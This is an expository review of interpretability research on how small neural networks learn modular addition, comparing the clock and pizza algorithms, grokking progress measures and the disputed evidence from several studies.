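Training loss is also flat during circuit formation, so the usual curves don't show that the network is gradually replacing memorized answers with the clock algorithm over these 8,000 steps. The memorizing weights still affect its answers on unseen pairs, and test loss drops only when weight decay removes them. Accuracy measured with the key frequencies alone improves earlier. In all five runs, memorization was complete by about step 1,400, but the timing of the other two stages varied.

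Nanda's results support the MIT group's central idea that generalization depends on structure that forms slowly, but they correct the account of when it forms. In the MIT group's plots, the circle appeared only as test accuracy rose. The progress measures suggest that such structure had been growing long before then, hidden by the other directions in the embeddings. They also fit the late fall in the embeddings' effective dimension, since the weights in Nanda's networks became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during cleanup.

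The measures have a practical limit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues needed the final network to identify its key frequencies, though they suggest a version that checks all 56 possible frequencies. They also could not predict when test accuracy would jump.

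Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found hidden progress without choosing any frequencies. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At intervals they fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs, and tested it on unseen pairs, leaving the network unchanged. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, a period fixed in advance, training loss varied by less than 8% in each of 20 runs, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%. The separate output layer reached 90% more than 3,000 steps before the network did. The features could therefore support generalization well before the network's own output layer used them.

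The training rule moves the weights a fixed distance however small the gradient, which helps the features keep changing while the loss is flat. The result shows that a model can learn during a long plateau in the loss, but not that such plateaus last as long in ordinary training.

The role of weight decay in the three stages is less settled. In Nanda's main network, the sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup. Without regularization, the networks did not grok and excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no clock was forming. Networks grokked with dropout in place of weight decay, but never with an ℓ1 penalty. Notsawo and colleagues later induced grokking with an ℓ1 penalty.

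He and colleagues describe a different sequence for a two-layer network trained on 75% of the table for p = 23. Test loss fell sharply after memorization, with most of the improvement coming while the weight norm was still growing. During this stage, weight decay removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron as the dominant one continued to grow, so cleaning up the frequencies does not require the weights as a whole to shrink. Weight decay became the main force only after about step 10,000, when it slowly brought test accuracy close to 100%.

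## The pizza algorithm for modular addition

The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of its two inputs, which is easier for a network with learned attention. Zhong and colleagues instead trained a one-layer transformer with constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same fixed weight. The network still learned addition modulo 59, and its embeddings still formed circles, but it used a different method, which the researchers called the pizza algorithm. This algorithm works with points inside the circle rather than on its rim, where the clock algorithm stays. It needs absolute values instead of products, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

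### The midpoint of two embeddings

The algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two embeddings, E_ab = (E_a + E_b)/2. With E_a = (cos w_k a, sin w_k a), the identities for adding two cosines or two sines give

E_ab = cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

The vector in the second bracket has length 1, and its direction depends only on a + b. The number in front of it, cos(w_k(a − b)/2), depends only on a − b. The absolute value of this number is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. If the number is negative, the midpoint lies in the direction opposite to the vector.

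Pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre. This holds even when the sum wraps around, because adding p to a + b rotates the midpoint's direction by k half-turns, which leaves the line unchanged. For example, take an ordinary clock of radius 1, with p = 12 and k = 1. The pairs (2, 4) and (1, 5), which failed to form a parallelogram earlier, both have the answer 6, and their midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9, at distances 0.87 and 0.5 from the centre towards 3. The pair (7, 11) also has the answer 6, and its midpoint lies on the same line, 0.5 from the centre towards 9.

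Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line through the centre of the disc, and the lines are 15° apart. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, so the disc divides into 24 slices, like a pizza. Quanta Magazine describes the same idea with two arrows drawn from the centre to the numbers being added. The line that bisects the angle between the arrows runs through the slice for the sum of the two numbers.

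### Doubling the angle with absolute values

The line for an answer c lies at half of c's angle on the circle, so the network has to double the midpoint's angle before comparing it with the angles of the candidate answers. Doubling also makes it irrelevant which side of the centre the midpoint is on, because opposite directions differ by 180°, which doubles to a full turn.

Let t = w_k(a + b)/2. The exact formula for doubling, cos 2t = cos² t − sin² t, needs squares. Absolute values give an approximation:

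|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17. If the midpoint has coordinates (x, y), the network can compute

α = |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos w_k(a + b)

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · sin w_k(a + b)

The formula for β is the same calculation with the axes turned by 45°. The output layer then scores each candidate c by α cos w_k c + β sin w_k c. The two algorithms therefore have these logits:

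- Clock: cos(w_k(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

Both algorithms give the highest logit when c is the right answer. The pizza algorithm's extra factor brings every logit closer to zero as the two inputs move towards opposite sides of the circle.

Three sums on the ordinary clock show the effect. The last column gives the right answer's lead over its two neighbours. For the clock algorithm, this lead is 0.13 in every case.

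| Sum | Midpoint | Pizza factor | Lead over the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | (0.25, 0.07) | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 8 + 5 = 1 | (−0.68, −0.18) | 0.71 | 0.095 |
| 7 + 1 = 8 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

For 10 + 3, the midpoint lies in the direction 15°, which doubles to 30°, the position of 1. For 8 + 5, it lies on the same line but on the other side of the centre, at 195°, which doubles to 390°, or 30° again. The absolute values only approximately double the angle, giving about 27° in both cases, which is still much closer to 1 than to 0 or 2.

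For 7 + 1, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. All 12 candidates score 0. The clock's six opposite pairs have six different answers but share the same midpoint.

This weakness doesn't come from the absolute values used here. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y that treats x and y alike has the form cos((x − y)/2) · g(x + y) for some function g. A neuron that applies the same weights to both embeddings therefore gets no signal from a circle on which the two numbers are opposite. For this reason, they identify the pizza algorithm by the factor in its logits that depends on x − y, not by the exact circuit that produces the logits.

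### Making up for opposite pairs

If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite. With p = 59, the factor never falls below 0.027, so in exact arithmetic the pizza formula always gives the right answer. But the right answer's lead over its neighbours is only 0.0057 when the two inputs are equal, and it falls to 0.00015 for the worst pairs, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network can change the answer.

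Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. The constant-attention network had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 have a factor of 0.027 on the first circle, but 0.53 on the second and 0.34 on the third.

He and colleagues worked out what happens when a network uses every frequency equally, for neurons that square their inputs. The factor is then cos²(w_k(a − b)/2), which equals half of 1 + cos(w_k(a − b)). Multiplying this by the clock term gives

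½ cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w_k(2b − c))

Summing over all frequencies turns each of these waves into a single spike. One spike is at the right answer, and two false ones, half as high, are at 2a and 2b. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, the correct spike is at 13 and the false ones are at 20 and 6. The correct spike is the tallest by a wide margin for every pair, so the weakness no longer causes errors.

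Zhong and colleagues also found a more specific remedy, which they call an accompanying pizza. It is a second circle with twice the frequency of the first. Numbers half a turn apart on the first circle are a full turn apart on the second, so they land on the same point. The midpoint on the second circle is

cos(w_k(a − b)) · (cos w_k(a + b), sin w_k(a + b))

This already lies along the answer's angle, so the network doesn't need to double anything. It only has to reverse the sign, which gives candidate c the score

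−cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

For opposite numbers, the first part, −cos(w_k(a − b)), equals 1, and the right answer scores highest. For 7 + 1, both numbers are at 60° on the circle with k = 2. Reversing the sign gives 240°, the position of 8. For numbers close together, the accompanying pizza lowers the right answer's score, but the main pizza is strongest there.

### Evidence from two transformers

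Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, each trained on 80% of the 3,481 pairs for p = 59. Model A had constant attention and Model B had ordinary learned attention. The researchers concluded that Model A used the pizza algorithm and Model B the clock. (One sentence in their paper swaps the labels.)

The first test measured how a logit responds to small changes in each embedding. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, because the derivative of x_a · x_b is x_b with respect to x_a and x_a with respect to x_b. The gradients with respect to the two embeddings were almost identical in Model A, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and usually different in Model B, where the average was 0.33.

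Model A's nearly symmetric gradients are strong evidence against a clock but weak evidence for a pizza, because constant attention almost guarantees them whatever algorithm the model learns. Apart from a connection that carries the second input around the attention layer, the rest of the model receives only an equally weighted sum of the two embeddings.

The logits provide a more specific test. For the right answer, c = a + b, so the cosine that both formulas share equals 1. The right answer's logit should therefore be the same for every pair under the clock algorithm but vary with a − b under the pizza algorithm. In Model A, this logit was roughly constant among pairs with the same difference and changed from one difference to another. Model B did not show this pattern.

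The pattern became clearer when the researchers kept only one circle at a time. Their method, circle isolation, replaces the embeddings with their projection onto two principal components, such as the first and second or the third and fourth, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. With a single circle, Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on a − b.

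The researchers then compared all 59³ logits of the isolated Model A with both formulas:

| Circle | Frequency | Variance explained by the pizza formula | Variance explained by the clock formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 99.2% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.2% | 75.6% |
| 3 | 44 | 99.3% | 75.4% |

The 99% is the best evidence in the paper that Model A's circles work as the derivation says. The clock's 75% is less informative, and it doesn't mean that Model A is partly a clock. The two formulas differ only by a factor that is never negative, so even a model that followed the pizza formula exactly would score about 80% against the clock formula on this measure.

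Accuracy also shows how much the circles depend on one another. Model A got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with all three. Model B reached 100% with three. In the isolated Model B, however, the right answer's logit varied with a + b, whereas under the clock formula it would be constant. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the first two steps of the clock still worked almost perfectly, but that the final scoring step became inaccurate without the other circles.

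All three of Model A's circles had accompanying pizzas. When the researchers isolated these, the formula with the reversed sign explained 97–98% of the variation in the logits. The accompanying pizzas did little for the finished network, though. They achieved only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, and removing them lowered Model A's accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. (A footnote gives 99.7% as the accuracy of the three main circles, which conflicts with the 91.4% in the main text. The higher figure probably includes the embeddings' other directions.)

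Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying pizzas form early in training to compensate for opposite pairs, and that weight decay later makes them less important. In a constant-attention network examined after 600 passes through the data, removing one accompanying pizza lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. This fits the conjecture, but the effect is small and comes from a single network.

### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

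The derivation uses four absolute values, but trained networks use many more. Zhong and colleagues analyzed a related network with two ReLU layers and no attention, and found 44 neurons working on one circle. They combined the neurons' outputs using the network's own weights and plotted the result against the midpoint's direction t. It closely followed a wave proportional to cos(2t + 2), so these neurons doubled the angle. But the plot doesn't show why 44 seemingly arbitrary sets of weights add up to such a smooth wave.

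Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found an explanation in constant-attention transformers trained on the same task. Each neuron responds mainly to one circle. Apart from its scale and the factor that depends on a − b, its input is

cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ is a fixed angle called the neuron's input phase. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is proportional to

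cos(w_k c + 2φ)

The output phase is thus twice the input phase. The phases of the different neurons are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions then amounts to estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles, one for each neuron. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

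The integral from −π to π equals the clock term. Multiplying this by |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron on the circle, gives the pizza algorithm's logit. If the midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, different neurons switch on, but the integral has the same value.

The MIT formula is a coarse version of this sum. Its four absolute values correspond to phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The minus sign in |cos t| − |sin t| arises because doubling the phases 0° and 90° gives 0° and 180°, which are a half-turn apart.

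The integral also explains why a network benefits from more neurons. With four evenly spaced phases, the doubled angle is off by up to 3.2°. This error is harmless when p = 12, because neighbouring answers are 30° apart. When p = 59, they are only 6.1° apart, so an error of more than 3.05° gives the wrong answer. Eight evenly spaced phases, or 16 ReLU neurons, reduce the largest error to about 0.35°.

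*ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, an earlier version of the work, contrasts this picture with the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches. Each neuron contributes a small part of an area rather than detecting a particular answer, and the answer comes only from the total.

For the four circles in their main network, Yip and colleagues found that the sum over neurons differed from the integral by only 3–5% of the integral's average size. They also used the weights to calculate upper limits on this error, without running the network on every input, and got values between 48% and 70%. Any limit below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about the weights, but these limits are more than ten times the actual errors and too loose to guarantee correct answers.

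The pattern was common but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, the output phases were close to twice the input phases on every circle, and in 54 the phases were roughly evenly spread. The integration error was still below 10% for 82% of the circles, so the approximation often works even when the spacing is uneven.

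Two other studies support the account. *interpreting modular addition in mlps*, a LessWrong forum post, examined a network with one hidden layer and separate input weights for a and b, trained on addition modulo 113. Each neuron's output phase was close to the sum of its two input phases. This relation becomes Yip's doubling rule when the input phases are equal. The post then tested the rule by building untrained networks from neurons with random frequencies and phases. Accuracy was above 95% with 256 neurons and 100% with 512.

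He and colleagues found the doubled phases and their even spread in two-layer ReLU networks. For neurons that square their inputs, they also derived the doubling from the training equations, where growing weights make the two phases align faster and faster.

### Pizza neurons with clock-like outputs

Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fitted better than the pizza formula across all the logits of their main network, explaining 98% of the variation compared with 86%. The MIT derivation doesn't predict this, because the network had constant attention and so couldn't use attention to multiply its inputs.

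They resolved the puzzle by splitting the ReLU function into two halves:

ReLU(x) = |x|/2 + x/2

When they kept only the contribution of the absolute-value half, the result reversed. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation and the clock formula 85%. The absolute-value half carried out the pizza algorithm, and the linear half changed the final logits.

For a neuron's main frequency, the linear half cancels out when the phases are evenly spread. He and colleagues confirmed that their network didn't depend on it by replacing ReLU after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, which is chance for p = 23, with x or x³, which have no part that behaves like |x|.

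But most neurons in Yip's networks also respond weakly to a second frequency, which in about 84% of cases is twice the first. A neuron with a main frequency of 12, for example, also responds to 24. The phase of this second wave is about twice the main input phase plus half a turn. It therefore matches the neuron's output weights with the opposite sign, and the linear half passes it on to the logits as a multiple of

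−cos(w_k(a − b)) · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is the formula for the accompanying pizza. Adding it to the main pizza changes the factor in front of the clock term to

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| − λ cos(w_k(a − b))

where λ is the relative strength of the doubled frequency. With λ = 0.42, the combined factor ranges only from 0.42 to 0.72, whereas the pizza's factor ranges from 0 to 1. The clock formula would then explain about 99% of the variation in the logits, although every neuron still worked on midpoints.

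The doubled frequency therefore mattered much more in Yip's main network than in Model A. Weight decay may explain the difference. Zhong and colleagues set it to 2 and suspected that this had weakened the accompanying pizzas, while Yip and colleagues set it to only 0.01.

A network's logits can thus look like those of the clock algorithm even when its neurons carry out the pizza algorithm. This weakens the case that Model B uses the clock algorithm, because that case rests partly on the model's logits. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined both MIT models and found the pizza's disc of midpoints just before the ReLU layer in Model B as well as Model A.

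## Which algorithm a network learns, and whether the two are distinct

The disc in Model B conflicts with the main conclusion Zhong and colleagues reached in 2023, that constant attention leads a network to the pizza algorithm and learned attention leads it to the clock. They did not examine the inputs to Model B's ReLU layer. They compared many networks using two numbers that a program can calculate for any trained network.

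### Two measures

Gradient symmetricity turns the earlier comparison of gradients into a score. Let Q_abc be the logit for candidate c when the inputs are a and b. Then

gradient symmetricity = average of cos ∠(∂Q_abc/∂E_a, ∂Q_abc/∂E_b)

Here cos ∠ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and the average covers 100 random triples (a, b, c). The score is 1 if making the same small change to either embedding has the same effect.

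Distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs. If L_ab is that logit and std is the standard deviation,

distance irrelevance = (1/p) Σ_d std_a(L_{a,a+d}) / std_{a,b}(L_ab)

The numerator is the variation among pairs with the same difference d, averaged over all differences. The denominator is the variation over all pairs. If the logit depends only on a − b, as in the pizza algorithm, the numerator is zero.

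| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (constant attention) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Model B (learned attention) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

According to Zhong and colleagues, pizzas typically have a distance irrelevance between 0 and 0.4, and clocks between 0.4 and 1. They use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock, because a clock multiplies its inputs, which makes the gradients with respect to those inputs differ. When the two measures disagree, the researchers treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a pizza.

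Neither measure can confirm that a network uses the clock algorithm. In an exact clock, the correct answer has the same logit for every input pair, so distance irrelevance is zero divided by zero. In practice, small errors determine the value, and random errors give about 0.99 for p = 59. A memorized table with random variation in its logits would score the same. A high value therefore shows only that the logit doesn't depend on a − b. "Clock" is partly a default label for circular networks that lack the pizza's features.

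### Varying attention and width

To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues trained networks between the two designs. They replaced each learned attention matrix M with

M′ = (attention rate) × M + (1 − attention rate) × J

where J is a matrix of ones. An attention rate of 0 gives Model A's design and a rate of 1 gives Model B's. They trained one-layer transformers of width 128 with random attention rates, then varied the width between 32 and 512 as well. The width is the number of entries in each embedding, and the ReLU layer has four times as many neurons.

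At width 128, the measures shifted clearly from pizza to clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks needed a higher rate to shift, and the boundary on a plot of attention rate against width was almost a straight line. The researchers explain this by the relative strength of the network's parts. Attention can multiply the inputs, which favours a clock, while the linear and ReLU layers favour a pizza. In a wider network those layers handle longer vectors, but each attention weight is still a single number, so attention has relatively less influence.

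This explanation implies that a wide enough network could learn the pizza algorithm even with full attention. The researchers trained transformers of width 1,024 at an attention rate of 1, and after several tries found one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. So even by the 2023 measures, a network with learned attention doesn't always learn the clock algorithm.

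The shift in distance irrelevance is better evidence than the shift in gradient symmetricity. Constant attention almost guarantees symmetric gradients, so some loss of symmetry is expected once attention can vary, but nothing in the design forces the logits to depend less on a − b. The shift also appeared when the researchers replaced ReLU with a smoother nonlinear function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input.

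Some networks may combine the two algorithms. Each circle contributes separately to the logits, so one could work as a clock and another as a pizza. The researchers suggest that such hybrids exist near the boundary. They also followed one network with full attention through training. Its logits showed an early pizza-like pattern that gradually faded.

### Networks without clean circles

Zhong and colleagues' main diagrams include only networks with circular embeddings, which leaves out most of the networks they trained. They measured circularity using the first four principal components of the embeddings. For each component, they found the single wave that accounts for the largest share of its squared size. Circularity is the average of these four shares, and a network needed at least 99.5% to count as circular. Models A and B both had about 99.8%.

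| Layers | Share of transformers with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

These figures probably understate how common circles are. If two circles have the same size, principal component analysis may mix their waves in one component, so a network made entirely of perfect circles can fail the test. A network also fails if each of the four components has just 1% of its squared size outside the main wave.

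Some embeddings looked different, however. In one network, the first component formed a line once the researchers reordered the numbers. In another, the first three components traced a looping three-dimensional curve similar to a Lissajous figure, the path of a point that swings at different rates in different directions. The researchers did not work out how these networks add.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes the looping curves to plotting components with different frequencies against each other. In a network trained on addition modulo 91, the first two components had frequency 35 and the next two had frequency 8. Plotting the first against the second gave a circle, but plotting the first against the third gave a tangled curve. The paper presents this as the answer to all the open questions about non-circular embeddings. This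 can explain the looping curves, but not the low shares in the table, because circularity tests each component separately. This network could score high on it whichever components are plotted together.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, give a reason to expect circles. They compare a circle with an arrangement that places all p answers equally far apart, which needs p − 1 dimensions. The equidistant arrangement has a lower cross-entropy loss by at most a fixed amount, while the circle has a lower regularization penalty by an amount proportional to p. The circle therefore has the lower total loss when regularization is stronger than a threshold proportional to 1/p. The comparison covers only these two arrangements, so it doesn't explain why networks use several circles or why some form other shapes.

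The MIT group found another exception in ReLU networks without attention. Some of these networks added the two embeddings, while others concatenated them into one longer vector, which lets the first layer apply different weights to each input. The networks with one hidden layer and concatenated embeddings were usually non-circular and had very high distance irrelevance. When the researchers isolated the circles in a circular example, its logits resembled but did not match those of an isolated clock.

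### One template for both algorithms

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025), Gavin McCracken, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks follow one abstract scheme, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact theorem splits a modular sum into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, the sum 10 + 3 modulo 12 can be found from its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4, which are both 1. The numbers below 12 that leave remainder 1 are 1, 4, 7 and 10 when divided by 3, and 1, 5 and 9 when divided by 4. Only 1 is in both sets, so it is the answer. Sets of numbers with the same remainder are called cosets.

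On some of the circles described earlier, several numbers share a point, and each such point represents one of these cosets. With p = 12, frequency 4 groups the numbers by their remainder modulo 3, and frequency 3 groups them by their remainder modulo 4. A prime modulus has no such circles.

The paper therefore replaces exact cosets with approximate ones. Modulo 66, frequency 11 puts the numbers 0, 6, 12, ..., 60 at the same point. Modulo 67, it spreads them over an arc of 54°, so a neuron that responds strongly to one of them also responds to the others, though less strongly to those farther away. In general, an approximate coset around c is a set

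{c − rd, ..., c − d, c, c + d, ..., c + sd}

Here d is the step between neighbouring points on the circle, and r and s are the numbers of steps included on each side.

The three frequencies in Model A show how such sets can single out an answer. For p = 59 and the answer 20, the numbers within two steps on each circle are:

| Frequency | Step | Approximate coset around 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 6, 13, 20, 27, 34 |
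| 3 | 20 | 39, 0, 20, 40, 1 |
| 44 | 55, or −4 | 28, 24, 20, 16, 12 |

Only 20 appears in all three sets. Real neurons are less selective, because a wave is positive over about half the circle. The network adds graded scores instead of taking the intersection of sets. On their project page, He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

### Why about log p frequencies are enough

A wrong answer can score nearly as high as the right one only if the two lie close together on nearly every circle. Each additional circle with a random frequency reduces the chance of this by a roughly constant factor. There are p − 1 wrong answers to exclude, so the number of circles needs to grow only in proportion to log p.

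*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* derives a formula for this. With m random frequencies, the right answer scores m and a wrong answer c scores Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), summed over the frequencies. The right answer then leads every wrong one by more than a share s of m, with probability at least q, if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/s) − 1)

For a lead of about 16% and a 50% chance of success, this simplifies to m > ln p. The minimum is therefore 5 frequencies for p = 59 and 14 for p = 1,000,000. Raising the chance of success to 95% adds about 2.3 to the required m.

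The proof approximates 1 − cos x as x²/2, which overstates the lead when x is large. For a prime modulus, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, gives the same logarithmic growth without this approximation, though with a larger constant.

The experiments fit the prediction. In ReLU networks and in transformers with constant or learned attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus p, for moduli up to several thousand. The exception was ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which used about p/2 frequencies. Adding trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer sharply reduced that number, and the authors don't know why.

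The evidence for the link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is mixed. The researchers first expected networks to prefer frequencies that give exact cosets, and networks did so for modulus 66 (2 × 3 × 11). But for modulus 91 (7 × 13), networks showed no such preference across 100,000 random starts, and the frequencies were spread as evenly as for the prime modulus 89.

The scheme covers both the clock and the pizza because it is very broad. The authors acknowledge that their theorem on approximate cosets holds for any neuron that computes a sinusoidal function. Almost any network that adds with circles therefore fits the scheme, whatever operation it uses to combine its inputs. The logarithmic count doesn't distinguish the scheme from the clock algorithm either, because the formula for m starts from the clock's logits.

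### A disc in both released models

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, largely the same group, made a more specific claim in December 2025. They compared the preactivations of the first ReLU layer, the values its neurons compute before ReLU is applied. Their starting point was what they call a simple neuron, whose preactivation is

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + ψ)

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. The identity for adding cosines turns this into

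2 cos((w_k(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2) · cos((w_k(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2)

The second factor determines which pairs of numbers give no signal in a neuron. If φ = ψ in every neuron, all neurons with the same frequency give no signal for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ − ψ varies between neurons, each neuron gives no signal for different pairs, and the others can provide the missing signal.

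Their theorem describes all the neurons with one frequency together. It assumes that:

- there are at least two such neurons, and all of them are simple,
- the phases for the two inputs follow the same probability distribution,
- the phases vary continuously instead of taking only a few values.

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the preactivations almost surely form the disc of the pizza algorithm. Each input pair (a, b) lies on this disc at E_a + E_b, the sum of its two points on the circle.

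If the phases are independent, the preactivations form a torus, the surface of a ring, which needs four coordinates:

(cos w_k a, sin w_k a, cos w_k b, sin w_k b)

The torus keeps the positions of both inputs. On an ordinary clock, the pairs (7, 1) and (8, 2) both fall at the centre of the disc, but they are different points on the torus.

The theorem excludes the clock only because it assumes simple neurons, which add a function of a to a function of b. The clock needs cos w_k(a + b), which can't be written as such a sum. The dispute therefore depends on whether trained neurons are simple.

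Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the neurons of one frequency from each of two models that the MIT group had released, 17 neurons from Model A and 21 from Model B. In both models, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. In a network with concatenated inputs, four components each explained about 25%, as expected for a torus.

The 99% figure implies that the phases typically differed by less than about 11°, because with evenly spread phases the disc's share of the variation is the average of cos²((φ − ψ)/2). A clock signal would need two more dimensions, so it can account for less than 1% of the variation at that frequency. This contradicts the 2023 account of Model B, in which attention multiplies the inputs before they reach the ReLU layer.

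### Evidence from hundreds of networks

To see how typical these two models are, the researchers trained more networks for p = 59. The number is 703 across four designs according to the main text, but 703 of each design according to an appendix. For every neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. When the phases are equal, a and b in this pair are at the same point on the circle.

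They compared the designs by maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The discrepancy was 0.02–0.03 between transformers with constant and learned attention, and 0.17–0.21 between either transformer and the concatenating networks. The difference between the transformers was still statistically significant.

The researchers also counted holes in the arrangement of preactivations to identify its shape. A disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two independent loops around a hollow interior. They trained each design at each depth from 100 random starts. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer and the networks that added their embeddings mostly formed discs, while the networks that concatenated them formed tori. In later layers, all four designs moved towards circles.

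Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice", which is a broader claim than their evidence supports. In transformers with learned attention, some first-layer neurons combined a simple wave with a weaker wave in a + b, the clock's signal. The researchers describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that produces some of this signal but not enough for every neuron. Their experiments also don't cover Nanda's network for p = 113, in which two attention heads multiplied waves.

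Deeper networks show more of the clock's signal, which consists of waves in a + b. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that simple waves fit the first layer well over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays. In later layers of transformers, a good fit also required the waves in a + b. A network that starts with a disc can therefore still represent the sum as an angle before its output layer.

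The researchers also recalculated the two MIT measures, using all combinations of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity. The two kinds of transformer had overlapping values on both measures. But the discrepancy between them was 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, and the paper's table labels the latter a very strong difference. This conflicts with the paper's statement that the two designs are very close under all metrics.

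Two networks can share the disc and still have different gradients, because the disc describes preactivations only for the 3,481 actual pairs. A gradient measures how the logits would respond if an embedding moved slightly, and with learned attention, that movement also changes the attention weights.

### What counts as the same algorithm

Part of the dispute is about how much two networks must share to count as using the same algorithm. Both groups require more than correct answers. If correct answers were enough, every network with 100% accuracy would qualify, including one that has memorized the whole table.

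The 2023 logit measurements still hold. Model A's logits depend strongly on a − b, and Model B's depend on it much less. The later experiments found many networks in between, which shows that the difference is one of degree. Logits also don't reliably indicate which operation produced them, since Yip and colleagues found clock-like logits in a network whose neurons carried out the pizza algorithm.

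Internal geometry gives the clearest evidence against the 2023 contrast. The released Model B has the pizza algorithm's disc where the clock algorithm predicts a circle. The disc now appears in both kinds of transformer, which supports the pizza algorithm but weakens the claim that changing the attention rate switches a network from one algorithm to another. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared only attention rates of 0 and 1, so their results don't show what happens to the geometry in between. They also trained with a weaker penalty on the weights than the MIT group, which may have affected the outcome in their larger sample, though not in the released models.

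The torus complicates their argument for universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar internal solutions. They count the disc and the torus as members of one family, because adding coordinates turns the torus into the disc:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄)

But this step loses information. A network with a disc needs several circles or some other way to handle opposite pairs, and a network with a torus doesn't. By a strict standard, concatenating the inputs produces a different internal solution, so the paper removes one counterexample to universality but adds another. The networks all have the same solution only at the level of the abstract template, which rules out very little.

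### A further test with different learning rules

In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues tested whether networks trained with different learning rules use the same algorithm. By learning rule they mean both the method that assigns each neuron its share of the error and the optimizer that updates the weights. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31.

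Under every rule that led to grokking, distance irrelevance was above 0.97. For the three rules the researchers examined most closely, adding the pizza formula to the clock formula explained at most 0.12 percentage points more of the variation in the logits. For artificial logits built from the pizza formula, it explained 19 points more. The researchers conclude that none of their networks used the pizza algorithm and that all shared the same wave-based computation.

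The first conclusion is well supported but expected, because these networks received concatenated inputs. The MIT group had already found high distance irrelevance in such networks, and the 2025 study found tori in them. The second conclusion is less specific than it sounds, because the study's checks can't distinguish a clock from a torus whose later layers produce clock-like logits. Random errors alone would give a distance irrelevance of about 0.98 for p = 31, and the study did not measure gradient symmetricity.

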